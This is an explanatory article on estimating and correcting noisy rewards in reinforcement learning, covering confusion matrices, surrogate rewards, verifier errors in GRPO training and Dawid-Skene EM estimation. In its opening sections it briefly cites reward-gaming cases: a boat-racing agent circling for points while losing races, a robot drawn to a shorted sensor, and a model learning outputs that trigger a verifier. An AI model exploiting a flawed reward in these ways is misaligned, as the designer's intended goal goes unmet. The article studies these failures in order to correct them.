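# Recovering reward noise structure in reinforcement learning without ground-truth labels

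## What is reward noise, and what does it mean to recover its structure?

Reward noise is the gap between the reward the designer of a learning program intends and the reward the program receives. It arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. Its goal is to find the policy, or rule for picking actions, with the largest expected total reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, gives the usual formal version, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward that may itself be random. A discount factor between 0 and 1 often makes later rewards count for less.

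CartPole, a common test task, is a very simple example of such a process. The state describes a moving cart with a pole standing on it, the actions push the cart left or right, and every step earns +1 until the pole tips too far. An agent that maximises its total reward therefore learns to keep the pole up. It learns this only because the rewards are correct, and it has no way to check them.

### True reward and observed reward

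*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna et al., 2017) distinguishes the true reward, which the designer intends and the agent never sees, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a small lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets. It earned a high observed reward but lost every race. In a hypothetical example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and registers the maximum reward, which gives the robot an incentive to stay there.

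Less exotic errors are more common. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) names three sources, which are robot sensors whose readings shift with temperature and lighting, human instructors who give very different feedback on the same behaviour, and adversaries who tamper with the signal. Language model training has since added another source, the verifier, which is a program or model that scores a response as right or wrong. A verifier that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", an example from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. Unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code on sample inputs, pass a faulty program if the fault shows only on inputs the tests don't include.

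### The confusion matrix

Wang and colleagues model reward noise by adding a confusion matrix, C, to the ordinary decision process, leaving the states, actions and transitions unchanged. Suppose the reward can take only a few levels. At each step the environment produces a true reward at one of these levels, but the agent receives a level drawn at random according to the fixed probabilities in C. The entry in row i, column j is the probability of observing level j when the true level is i, so each row sums to 1. For a continuous reward, they divide the range into intervals and treat each interval as a level.

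Here is a table for two levels, 0 (low) and 1 (high):

| | observed 0 | observed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **true 0** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **true 1** | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Two error rates determine all four entries of the matrix. The false-positive rate (FP) is the probability that a true low reward is observed as high, here 0.1. The false-negative rate (FN) is the probability that a true high reward is observed as low, here 0.3. The quantity J = 1 − FP − FN, here 0.6, measures how much of the signal remains after the noise. J is also the determinant of the matrix, 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6.

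Statisticians call J Youden's index, and *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) explains how to interpret it. At J = 1, the observed reward is always right. At J = 0, it carries no information about correctness, as when a checker passes 40% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Below zero, the checker passes wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones, and an agent that follows the reward gets worse.

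Recovering the structure of the noise means recovering every entry in the table, because J alone does not determine them. Swapping the two error rates, so that FP is 0.3 and FN is 0.1, leaves J at 0.6 but changes the main error from rejecting correct answers to accepting wrong ones. Real checkers differ in which error they make more often. Gupta and Joshi report measurements by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

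### Why averaging does not remove the noise

Some reward noise cancels out over many observations, as the word "noise" suggests. If the noise has mean zero, the mean of N independent readings centres on the true reward, and its variance is that of one reading divided by N. In *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018) added zero-mean random noise to the rewards of four simulated robots and trained the agents on a running prediction of the reward, in effect a learned average, instead of the raw reading. The agents beat the best baseline on all four robots at every noise level tested, but did slightly worse than it without noise.

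Confusion-matrix noise is different because its errors do not cancel. Take a state-action pair whose true reward is always 1, under the table above. The agent observes 1 on 70% of visits and 0 on the rest. After 100 visits the average is about 0.7, give or take 0.05; after 10,000 visits it is 0.7, give or take 0.005. More data only makes the agent surer of a wrong number. With levels 0 and 1, the average observed reward settles on

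FP + J × (true reward),

which is 0.1 for a true 0 and 0.7 for a true 1. Noise with this property is biased.

The bias from multiplying by J does fairly little harm as long as J is positive, since shrinking every reward by the same factor doesn't change the ranking of policies. Romoff and colleagues' method still helped in an experiment with roughly this sort of noise. With probability ε, they replaced the reward with a random number between −1 and 1, so the average observed reward was 1 − ε times the true one.

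The added constant FP is more dangerous because the agent collects it at every step. Suppose one policy finishes a job in a single step and earns a true reward of 1, while another runs for 20 steps and earns nothing. Under the table above, with no discounting, the first policy has an expected observed reward of 0.7 and the second has 20 × 0.1 = 2, so an agent would learn to prefer the second even with unlimited data.

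Wang and colleagues tested averaging on CartPole, with noise that turned some of the +1 rewards into −1s. Agents that only averaged their observed rewards, over sequences of 100, generally failed to reach the best policy. When more than half of the rewards flip, the average reward per step is negative (0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 at a flip rate of 0.7), so the agent maximizes its observed reward by dropping the pole at once. If C is known, a short formula can undo the bias, but C is usually unknown.

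### Which errors fit the table

Class-conditional noise depends only on the true reward level, so a single table can describe it. Systematic error depends on the state, the action or the response, as in the robot's shower example, so a policy can learn to seek it out or avoid it. In adversarial corruption, an opponent chooses the errors to mislead the agent.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) note in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that a verifier's FP and FN rates stay constant throughout training under class-conditional noise, but can drift under systematic error as the model learns which outputs trigger the verifier. When the rates drift, an agent has no fixed table of error rates to recover. Class-conditional noise is a strong assumption, and many real verifiers violate it. Some assumption is still necessary, because Everitt and colleagues proved that no agent can do well under every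 possible corruption.

The true reward can vary too. It is deterministic if it is the same every time a given state-action pair occurs, as with whether a chess move is legal, and stochastic if the environment draws it afresh each time, as with whether a customer clicks on an advertisement. The correction formula works in both cases, but the difference matters when estimating the table. If the observed reward for a pair is 1 on 70% of visits, the true reward may always be 1, with a false-negative rate of 0.3, or the true reward may be random and the sensor perfect. The estimation method of Wang and colleagues therefore assumes deterministic rewards.

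### Verifiers and GRPO

Much of the recent work on reward noise concerns language models. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The reward normally comes once, when the response is complete, so for most purposes the whole response counts as a single action.

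Earlier training methods took that reward from a model of human preferences. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) replaced this model with a verification function for tasks with checkable outcomes, such as mathematics, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The observed reward is the verifier's score, while the true reward is whether the response is in fact correct.

The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses (64 in that paper's experiments), and each response gets a score. The algorithm calculates a response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the response's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage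 less likely.

A group of four responses, one of them correct, illustrates the effect of a single verifier error. Without the error, the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If the verifier passes one of the wrong responses, the scores become 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages +1, +1, −1, −1, so training reinforces that wrong response as strongly as the correct one.

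A variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the divisions by the standard deviation and by response length. Liu and colleagues proposed it because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the responses get the same score. The variant also makes the effect of noise easier to work out. As Gupta and Joshi note, subtracting the group mean cancels the constant FP, so class-conditional noise only multiplies the average signal by J. In ordinary GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation introduces another factor.

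Repetition is also less useful with verifiers than in a small game, where an agent can return to the same state-action pair hundreds of times and get a new reward reading each time. A language model seldom writes the same long response twice, and if it does, a rule-based checker gives the same verdict, even if that verdict is wrong.

### The recovery problem

The problem is to find C from a record of states, actions and observed rewards. The possible reward levels are usually known, but the true reward of each state-action pair and the share of pairs at each true level are not.

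With two levels, that means finding two numbers, FP and FN. With M levels, it means finding M × (M − 1) numbers, since each row has M entries that must sum to 1. Wang and colleagues divided the reward into 17 intervals for a control task of keeping a pendulum upright, so an unrestricted table for that task has 272 free entries.

The difficulty arises even with two reward levels and two state-action pairs. Suppose the agent observes a high reward on 70% of its visits to pair A and on 10% of its visits to pair B. If it knew that A's true reward is high and B's is low, it could infer that FN = 0.3 and FP = 0.1. Without that knowledge, the two frequencies have several possible explanations. Wang and colleagues call the estimation "challenging without knowing any ground truth reward information".

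A ground-truth label is the known true reward of a sample. A method that works without ground-truth labels cannot use even a few of them, which rules out the common practice of checking a few hundred responses by hand to count the verifier's mistakes. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri et al., 2026) estimates the probabilities that a reward flips and then corrects the training signal. According to Gupta and Joshi, its experiments with real reward models obtained those probabilities from a labelled calibration set, so the correction is relevant here, but that way of obtaining the probabilities is not label-free. Sending a sample of responses to a more reliable checker and treating its verdicts as the truth also counts as using labels.

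A method can still make general assumptions about the noise, such as that the observed reward is right more often than wrong. This assumption describes the table as a whole and does not reveal the true reward of any particular sample. A major difference between approaches is how much they have to assume about the noise.

"Label-free" has a second meaning in the language-model literature, where it often describes training without an answer key. The model answers the same question many times and its majority answer serves as the key, so the reward comes from the model itself. In the recovery problem, an outside source such as a sensor, an instructor or a verifier supplies the reward, and the unknown is how often that source is wrong and in which direction.

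## If the confusion matrix were known, how would a learner use it?

An agent that knew C could replace every observed reward with a corrected number and then learn as usual. The correction gives each observed level a fixed replacement value, which Wang and colleagues call a surrogate reward. These values are chosen so that they average out to the true reward, but the correction doesn't identify which readings are wrong.

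They adapted it from *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), in which Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues studied a program that learns to sort examples into two classes when some training labels have been flipped, at a known rate for each class. The program learns by minimising a loss, which measures how badly a prediction fits a label. Natarajan and colleagues replaced this loss with a weighted combination of the loss on the given label and the loss on the opposite label. They derived the weights from the two flip rates so that the new loss equals, on average, the loss on the correct label. In the surrogate reward, reward levels take the place of losses.

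### The surrogate reward

For levels 0 and 1, the formula is

surrogate reward = (observed reward − FP) / J.

The learner can subtract FP from each observed reward and divide by J. This inverts the relation from the previous section, where the average observed reward is FP + J × (true reward). With FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.3, an observed 1 becomes 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and an observed 0 becomes −0.1/0.6, or about −0.17. Neither number is a possible true reward, but the averages are right. When the true reward is 1, the agent receives 1.5 on 70% of visits and −0.17 on 30%, which averages to 1. When the true reward is 0, it receives 1.5 on 10% of visits and −0.17 on 90%, which averages to 0. The policy that ran for 20 steps and earned nothing now has an expected total of 0 instead of 2, so the agent no longer prefers it to the policy that completes the task.

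For any low level L and high level H, the surrogate values are

- for an observed H, ((1 − FP) × H − FN × L) / J
- for an observed L, ((1 − FN) × L − FP × H) / J.

Wang and colleagues flipped +1 rewards to −1 on CartPole. At a flip rate of 0.7 (with FP = 0), the correction changes an observed +1 to 5.67 and leaves an observed −1 unchanged. The corrected rewards then average 0.3 × 5.67 − 0.7 = 1, which is the true reward. At this noise level, a deep Q-network (a neural network that learns the value of each action) scored 186 out of a possible 200 when given the matrix and 17 when trained on the raw rewards.

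With more than two levels, let R be the column of true reward levels and R̂ the column of surrogate values. If the true level is i, the agent observes level j with probability C<sub>ij</sub>, so the expected surrogate reward is

C<sub>i1</sub>R̂<sub>1</sub> + C<sub>i2</sub>R̂<sub>2</sub> + … + C<sub>iM</sub>R̂<sub>M</sub>.

For the surrogate to be unbiased, this sum must equal R<sub>i</sub> for every i. In matrix form the requirement is CR̂ = R, and if C has an inverse, the solution is

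R̂ = C⁻¹R.

That is the whole proof. It also covers stochastic true rewards, because whichever level the environment draws, the surrogate averages out to that level.

C has an inverse if its determinant is not zero. With two reward levels the determinant is J, so the correction works even when J is negative. If both error rates are 0.7, J is −0.4, and the formula turns an observed 0 into 1.75 and an observed 1 into −0.75, which reverses the misleading signal. The correction fails only at J = 0, where the readings carry no information.

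### Convergence of Q-learning

An unbiased reward is useful only if a learning algorithm can work with it. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward the agent can get by taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the agent moves the entry for the pair it has just visited part of the way towards a new target:

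new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [surrogate reward + γ × largest Q in the next state].

Here γ is the discount factor and α is the step size. Wang and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the table converges with probability 1 to the correct values for the true reward. The step sizes for each state-action pair must sum to infinity, and their squares must have a finite sum, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The agent must therefore keep visiting every pair.

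The proof tracks the gap between the current table and the correct one. Since the surrogate equals the true reward on average, the reward terms cancel, and the expected error in each new target is at most γ times the largest error in the current table. Surrogate rewards are also bounded, so the random part of each update has limited variance, and the shrinking step sizes average it away. The proof guarantees convergence only in the limit. A separate theorem bounds the extra data by a factor of 1/det(C)².

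### When noise changes the best policy

An agent can find the best policy from the raw rewards if the noise doesn't change which policy is best. With two reward levels and J above 0, the best policy stays the same if all episodes have the same length, because the constant FP then adds the same amount to every policy's total. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) makes this argument for any constant added to a reward and extends it to tasks that never end.

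The ranking may change if the policy affects when an episode ends. That paper's example is a grid world in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. If the reward per step is shifted to +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal. Confusion-matrix noise can have the same effect even when J is well above 0. If a sensor reads −1 as +1 on 60% of steps and never misreads +1, J is 0.4, but the average observed reward per step is +0.2.

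Experiments in imitation learning show how strong the effect can be. In this setting, a second program rewards the agent according to how closely its behaviour resembles an expert's, and some formulas make this reward always positive or always negative. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents with always-positive rewards failed in every environment, and their episodes ran to the time limit. When the task was to walk to a particular door, agents with always-negative rewards ended episodes sooner than agents with neutral rewards but succeeded less often. These rewards contained no confusion-matrix noise, but a constant offset creates the same incentive whatever its source.

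One way to remove that incentive without knowing FP is to make all episodes equally long. Suppose the one-step job from the earlier example counted as lasting 20 steps, with 19 noisy readings of a true 0 after the agent finishes. The agent would then collect 0.7 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.6 on average, against 2 for the policy that achieves nothing. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) uses a related remedy in imitation learning, learning a reward for the state an episode enters when it ends.

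Varying episode length does not always cause trouble. In *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) ran CartPole with error rates of 0.1 to 0.4, equal in both directions. At those rates a step still earns a positive reward on average, so keeping the pole up remains the best policy. Consistent with this, a surrogate reward based on an estimated matrix gave a higher final score than the raw reward at only one of the four noise levels, although agents using it kept the pole up for longer during training at all four.

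Rescaling by J can also matter if the reward is only part of what the agent maximises. Language-model training often subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model. Noise shrinks the reward but not the penalty, so the best compromise moves closer to the original model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that, with a fixed penalty, training on noisy rewards settles at a strictly lower success rate.

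Dr. GRPO already removes FP by subtracting the group mean, so the correction only has to divide by J. In the same paper's experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers flipped rewards at known rates. With FP = 0.2 and FN = 0.3, the correction raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 65.9% to 70.6%, compared with 74.3% without noise. With FP = 0.4 and FN = 0.5, which leaves J at 0.1, accuracy rose from 48.4% to 56.3%. In principle, a weaker penalty would do much the same as dividing by J. Ordinary GRPO needs a further adjustment because it divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the rescaling.

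### Three reward levels

With three or more levels, noise can reverse a simple choice between two actions, even if each episode lasts a single step. Take the levels 0, 1 and 1.5, and a sensor that reads 0 and 1 correctly but reads 1.5 as 0 with probability 0.4:

| | observed 0 | observed 1 | observed 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **true 0** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **true 1** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **true 1.5** | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

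An action whose true reward is always 1.5 has an average observed reward of 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. An action whose true reward is always 1 has an average of 1, so the agent learns to prefer the worse action, even though the sensor reads every level correctly more than half the time. The surrogate reward leaves observed rewards of 0 and 1 unchanged and replaces an observed 1.5 with 2.5. The better action then averages 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5, which restores the correct ranking.

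Noise can change which policy looks best even when the average readings keep the reward levels in order. If the sensor misread 1.5 only 20% of the time, its average reading would be 1.2, which is still above 1. But a four-step policy that earns 1 at every step would have a true total of 4 and an average observed total of 4, while one that earns 1.5 three times and 0 once would have a true total of 4.5 and an average observed total of 3.6. To preserve every such comparison between episodes of equal length, the average readings must lie on a rising straight line when plotted against the true levels. Two levels with J above 0 always meet this condition. So does noise that sometimes replaces the reward with a random draw, whatever the number of levels, as long as neither the chance of replacement nor the draw depends on the true reward.

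### The price in variance

The surrogate reward has the right average but varies more between visits than the raw reading. For levels 0 and 1, its variance is FN × (1 − FN) / J² when the true reward is 1, and FP × (1 − FP) / J² when it is 0. With FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.3, the variance for a true reward of 1 is 0.58, compared with 0.21 for the raw reading. Over 100 such visits, the average surrogate reward has an expected value of 1 and a standard error of about 0.08, while the average raw reading is biased but has a standard error of about 0.05.

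The variance grows rapidly as J approaches 0. With equal error rates in both directions, it behaves as follows:

| Error rate | J | Surrogate for observed 1 | Surrogate for observed 0 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 3 | −2 | 6 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 25 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 25.5 | −24.5 | 625 |

Wang and colleagues prove a general bound. For M levels between 0 and R<sub>max</sub>, the variance of the surrogate is at least that of the true reward and at most

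M² × R<sub>max</sub>² / det(C)².

With two reward levels, the upper bound on the surrogate reward's variance is 4R<sub>max</sub>²/J². This bound scales correctly with J but is loose. For 0/1 rewards, the two surrogate values lie 1/J apart, so the variance cannot exceed 1/(4J²), a sixteenth of the bound.

With many reward levels, the variance bound can be so loose that it is nearly useless. Suppose a sensor has 17 evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1, reports the true level with probability 0.7, and otherwise picks one of the 17 at random. The determinant of its confusion matrix is 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.003, and the bound is about 26 million, but the actual variance of the corrected reward is below 0.2 for any fixed true reward. So the correction can be stable even when a large matrix has a tiny determinant.

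Wang and colleagues suggest blending the raw and corrected rewards to limit the variance, but this brings back part of the bias. (Their text and their algorithm use the blending weight η in opposite ways. In the reported experiments, η = 1 means full correction.) With FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.3, an equal mix cuts the variance for a true 1 from 0.58 to 0.37, but a true 0 now averages 0.05. The policy that runs for 20 steps and achieves nothing therefore collects 1 on average, against 0.85 for the policy that completes the task, so the agent again picks the wrong one. Preventing this requires a weight of at least 57% on the corrected reward. In the three-level example, 17% is enough, so the required weight depends on the task.

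A learner can also average the rewards, which works better on the surrogate than on the raw reward because the surrogate is unbiased. On CartPole at a noise rate of 0.7, Wang and colleagues found that averaging the surrogate improved the scores of four out of five algorithms, though they used an estimated matrix rather than a known one.

All of these corrections depend on the error rates, and *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) identifies the need to know them as the bottleneck in using such methods. Even a small mistake in the rates can matter when episodes vary in length. Suppose the agent knows that FN is 0.3 but believes FP is 0.05 when it is 0.1. After the correction, a true reward of 1 still averages 1, but a true reward of 0 averages 0.077. Over 20 steps this adds up to 1.54, and the agent again prefers the policy that achieves nothing.

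## How can the matrix be estimated from noisy rewards alone?

An agent can estimate the confusion matrix by guessing the true reward of each state-action pair and counting how often the observed rewards differ from the guess. Wang and colleagues built their method on this idea. They assume that each pair's true reward is deterministic, so the most common observed reward is a natural guess.

### The majority-vote estimator

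The agent keeps a list of observed rewards for every state-action pair. To estimate the matrix, it takes the most frequent reward on each list as the guessed true reward of that pair, breaking ties at random. It then pools the readings from all pairs with the same guess and works out what share of them falls at each reward level. The shares for guess i form row i of the matrix:

estimated C<sub>ij</sub> = (readings of level j at pairs with guess i) / (all readings at pairs with guess i).

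Suppose an agent has visited four pairs, with these results:

| Pair | Times observed 1 | Times observed 0 | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| X | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Y | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| Z | 2 | 18 | 0 |

W and Y together have 30 readings, and 10 are 0, so the estimated FN is 0.33. X and Z also have 30 readings, and 3 are 1, so the estimated FP is 0.1. The agent puts these rates into the surrogate formula, which turns an observed 1 into 1.59 and an observed 0 into −0.18. If the true rates are 0.3 and 0.1, the exact values are 1.5 and −0.17. The agent keeps learning from the corrected rewards, storing new readings and updating the matrix.

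With this estimate, the corrected rewards at pairs with guess i always average exactly to level i, so the correction is only as accurate as the guesses. The guesses are reliable if there are enough visits and the matrix is diagonally dominant, meaning that each true level is observed correctly more often than it is observed as any other single level.

### Starting without an estimate

At first the agent has no readings to count, so it sets the estimated matrix to the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. With this matrix, the agent treats every reading as correct, so the surrogate reward equals the observed one.

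Wang and colleagues give two rules for when the agent replaces the identity matrix. In their outline of the algorithm, the agent waits until it has enough readings for every pair, but in their full version for Q-learning, it waits only until the total number of stored readings reaches a set minimum.

A minimum total number of readings is easier to reach, but it can leave many pairs with very few, because an agent visits the pairs its policy favours far more often. Of 1,000 readings over 100 pairs, 900 might come from ten pairs, leaving about one for each of the rest. A single reading always matches the majority for its pair, so the agent counts no error there, whatever the true error rate. These pairs bias the estimate towards the identity matrix.

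### Bias from few visits

Pairs with several readings cause a milder form of the same bias. Suppose both error rates are 0.3 and the agent visits every pair three times. All three readings agree with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37, and the agent counts no errors. Otherwise one reading differs from the other two, and the agent counts one error in three. The average share of minority readings is therefore 0.63 / 3 = 0.21. If there are many pairs and half have a high true reward, the agent estimates both error rates at 0.21.

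More visits shrink the gap:

| Visits per pair | Estimated error rate | Average corrected reward, true 0 | Average corrected reward, true 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.210 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.254 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 11 | 0.288 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 21 | 0.298 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

In the earlier choice between a one-step job and 20 useless steps, the agent still chooses wrongly after five visits per pair, because the corrected total is about 1.9 for the useless policy and 0.91 for the useful one. After 11 visits per pair, the totals are about 0.56 and 0.97, so the agent chooses the useful policy.

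If the two error rates differ, the estimate of the smaller one can be too high. With FP = 0.1, FN = 0.3, three visits per pair and equal numbers of high and low pairs, the estimates are 0.12 for FP and 0.19 for FN. This happens because a truly high pair produces at least two 0s in three visits with probability 0.216. The agent then guesses that the pair is low, and if the third reading is a 1, it counts that correct reading as a false positive. The estimate of J is still too high, at 0.69 instead of 0.6, so the agent corrects too little.

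### Noise that changes during training

If the error rates change during training, old readings distort the estimate. Wang and colleagues therefore limit the length of each pair's list so that the agent learns only from recent observations. They tested this on a small decision process in which the agent earns 1 for reaching a particular state and 0 otherwise. The noise went through four stages:

| Steps | FP | FN | J |
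|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 to 30,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 30,000 to 50,000 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 50,000 to 70,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The estimated matrix adjusted to the new rates after each change. This was a favourable test, because neither error rate exceeded 0.3 and the process was small enough for the agent to revisit the same pairs many times.

While a list contains readings from before and after a change in the noise rates, the estimate lies between the old and new rates. For example, if the true FN falls from 0.3 to 0.1 at step 10,000, the estimate is about 0.2 when half the readings at the high pairs date from before the change. Shorter lists drop old readings sooner, but they bring back the bias from having few readings. The length limit also applies to each pair separately, so a pair that the agent rarely visits can keep outdated readings for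 a long time.

Old reward readings can do harm even when the noise stays the same, because an agent earns different rewards as its policy improves. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024) found this in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, whose method estimates the range of possible rewards during training. They tested it with noise-free rewards on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The agent scored 2,698 when it estimated the range from only the latest 20 rounds of training, and 1,668 when it used all past rounds.

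### When the majority is wrong

More visits do not help if the most common reading is wrong. In CartPole at a flip rate of 0.7, most readings are −1, so after enough visits the agent guesses −1 for every pair. It then counts the 30% of readings that are correct as false positives. Because it guesses +1 for no pair, it cannot estimate FN. If it leaves that row at its identity-matrix values, the corrected rewards average −1 per step, which is further from the true reward of +1 than the raw average of −0.4, even though the true matrix has an inverse.

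If both error rates are 0.7, the agent estimates both at 0.3. It then corrects an observed 1 to 1.75 and an observed 0 to −0.75, when the two values should be swapped. As a result, the corrected reward averages 1 when the true reward is 0, and 0 when the true reward is 1.

One bad row in the matrix is enough to make some of the agent's guesses wrong. Suppose a sensor reads the levels 0 and 1 correctly but reads 1.5 as 0 on 60% of visits. The matrix is invertible, with a determinant of 0.4, but the agent eventually guesses 0 for every pair worth 1.5. The correct reading only needs to be more common than any other single reading. If the sensor read 1.5 correctly on 40% of visits and as each of the other levels on 30%, the guess would still be right in the long run.

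This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' report that, on CartPole, the estimated error rates approached the true ones at flip rates of up to 0.9. With two reward levels, their formula cannot produce an error rate above 0.5, because at least half of the readings at every pair agree with the guess. An agent that knew every true reward in CartPole was +1 could find the flip rate by counting the −1s, but that would use ground truth, and the published algorithm contains no such step.

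A learned classifier can have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues train a neural network to predict the probability of each observed reward level from the state, action and next state, and treat the most probable level as the true one. They point out that Wang and colleagues' method ignores similarities between pairs, whereas a network can apply what it learns at one pair to similar ones. But if the sensor usually misreads a level, a well-trained network will predict the misreading.

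### Dawid and Skene's soft guesses

Wang and colleagues adapted their approach from methods for combining the judgements of several fallible people. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed an early method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often individual clinicians make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the right answers.

Their data included ratings of 45 patients' health before surgery. Five anaesthetists gave these ratings on a four-point scale after reading a standard form. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reanalyses the ratings and reports that one anaesthetist assessed the forms three times, several weeks apart, while the others assessed them once.

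In Dawid and Skene's model, every patient has an unknown true category and every clinician has a confusion matrix. Given the true category, the ratings are independent. The model applies to rewards if we treat each patient as a state-action pair and each rating as the reward observed on one visit. Repeated visits then replace multiple raters, much like the first anaesthetist's three readings. Because every reward comes from the same source, one matrix is enough. Pullin and colleagues call this version the homogeneous Dawid–Skene model.

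Dawid and Skene fitted the model by expectation-maximisation (EM), which replaces the majority vote's definite guess with a probability. For two reward levels, EM starts from rough values of FP, FN and π (the share of pairs whose true reward is high), then repeats two steps.

In the first step, it calculates how likely each pair is to be high. For a pair with a observed 1s and b observed 0s, it compares two weights:

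- high: π × (1 − FN)<sup>a</sup> × FN<sup>b</sup>
- low: (1 − π) × FP<sup>a</sup> × (1 − FP)<sup>b</sup>.

The probability p that the pair is high is the first weight divided by the sum of the two. If the current values are FP = 0.1, FN = 0.3 and π = 0.5, a pair with readings 1, 1, 0 is high with probability 0.94. A pair with readings 1, 0, 0 is high with probability 0.44, although a majority vote would call it low.

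In the second step, EM counts the errors again, with every pair counting partly as high and partly as low. The new values are

- FN = sum of p × b / sum of p × (a + b)
- FP = sum of (1 − p) × a / sum of (1 − p) × (a + b)
- π = average of p.

The pair with readings 1, 0, 0 therefore adds 0.44 × 2 errors to the FN count and 0.56 × 1 error to the FP count. The two steps repeat until the values converge, a procedure Dawid and Skene described as "slow but sure". No round lowers the probability of the observed readings under the estimated rates.

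The majority-vote estimate is a common starting point. The identity matrix cannot be used because it sets both error rates to 0. A pair with mixed readings would then be impossible at either true level, so both of its weights would be 0.

### What soft guesses improve

In the earlier example, with both error rates at 0.3 and three visits per pair, the majority vote gave an estimate of 0.21. If EM starts from that estimate and has very many pairs, its successive estimates are 0.261, 0.280, 0.290, 0.294 and 0.297, converging to 0.3. The majority vote estimate reached 0.298 only with 21 visits per pair.

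EM improves on majority voting by allowing for cases where most of the readings are wrong. When all three readings agree, majority voting counts no errors. But at an error rate of 0.3, all three readings are wrong in about 7% of unanimous sets, and EM includes those errors in its count.

Soft guesses also make better use of pairs with few visits. In the same example, when a pair has only one reading, EM sets the probability that the reading is wrong to its current estimate of the error rate, so the pair does not change that estimate, whereas a majority vote would count the reading as correct. The agent therefore has less need to wait for many readings of every pair, although the estimates are still imprecise when there are few pairs.

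A majority vote treats a narrow win the same as a unanimous one. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises this loss of information in a different setting, where a language model's most common answer stands in for the correct one. It also warns that the most common answer may reflect a systematic mistake, which cannot be detected by using soft guesses.

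### What soft guesses cannot fix

EM improves its estimates step by step and can stop at a local optimum, so the result may depend on the starting values. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), when Dawid and Skene proposed the method, nobody understood its convergence or knew whether the data determine the answer.

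EM also often estimates probabilities as exactly 0 or 1. Pullin and colleagues found such values in the 1979 results and in their own analysis, and consider them implausible. An estimate of 0 is permanent. For example, if the estimated FP is 0, a single observed 1 makes it certain under the model that a pair is high, so EM never counts another false positive. Pullin and colleagues avoid this by adding a prior, an initial assumption about the error rates. It is roughly equivalent to adding eight imaginary ratings to each row of the matrix, with 60% of them correct.

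Repeated errors are a more serious problem. The model assumes that errors are independent across visits, but a camera that misreads the reward in one badly lit corner may do so on every visit. Torrance (1994) studied the same problem in medical tests and found that the method underestimates the error rates of observers who tend to make the same mistakes, and overestimates those of any independent observers in the group. A rule-based verifier is the extreme case. It gives the same verdict every time it checks a response, so majority vote and EM both estimate the error rates as 0, however many verdicts are wrong.

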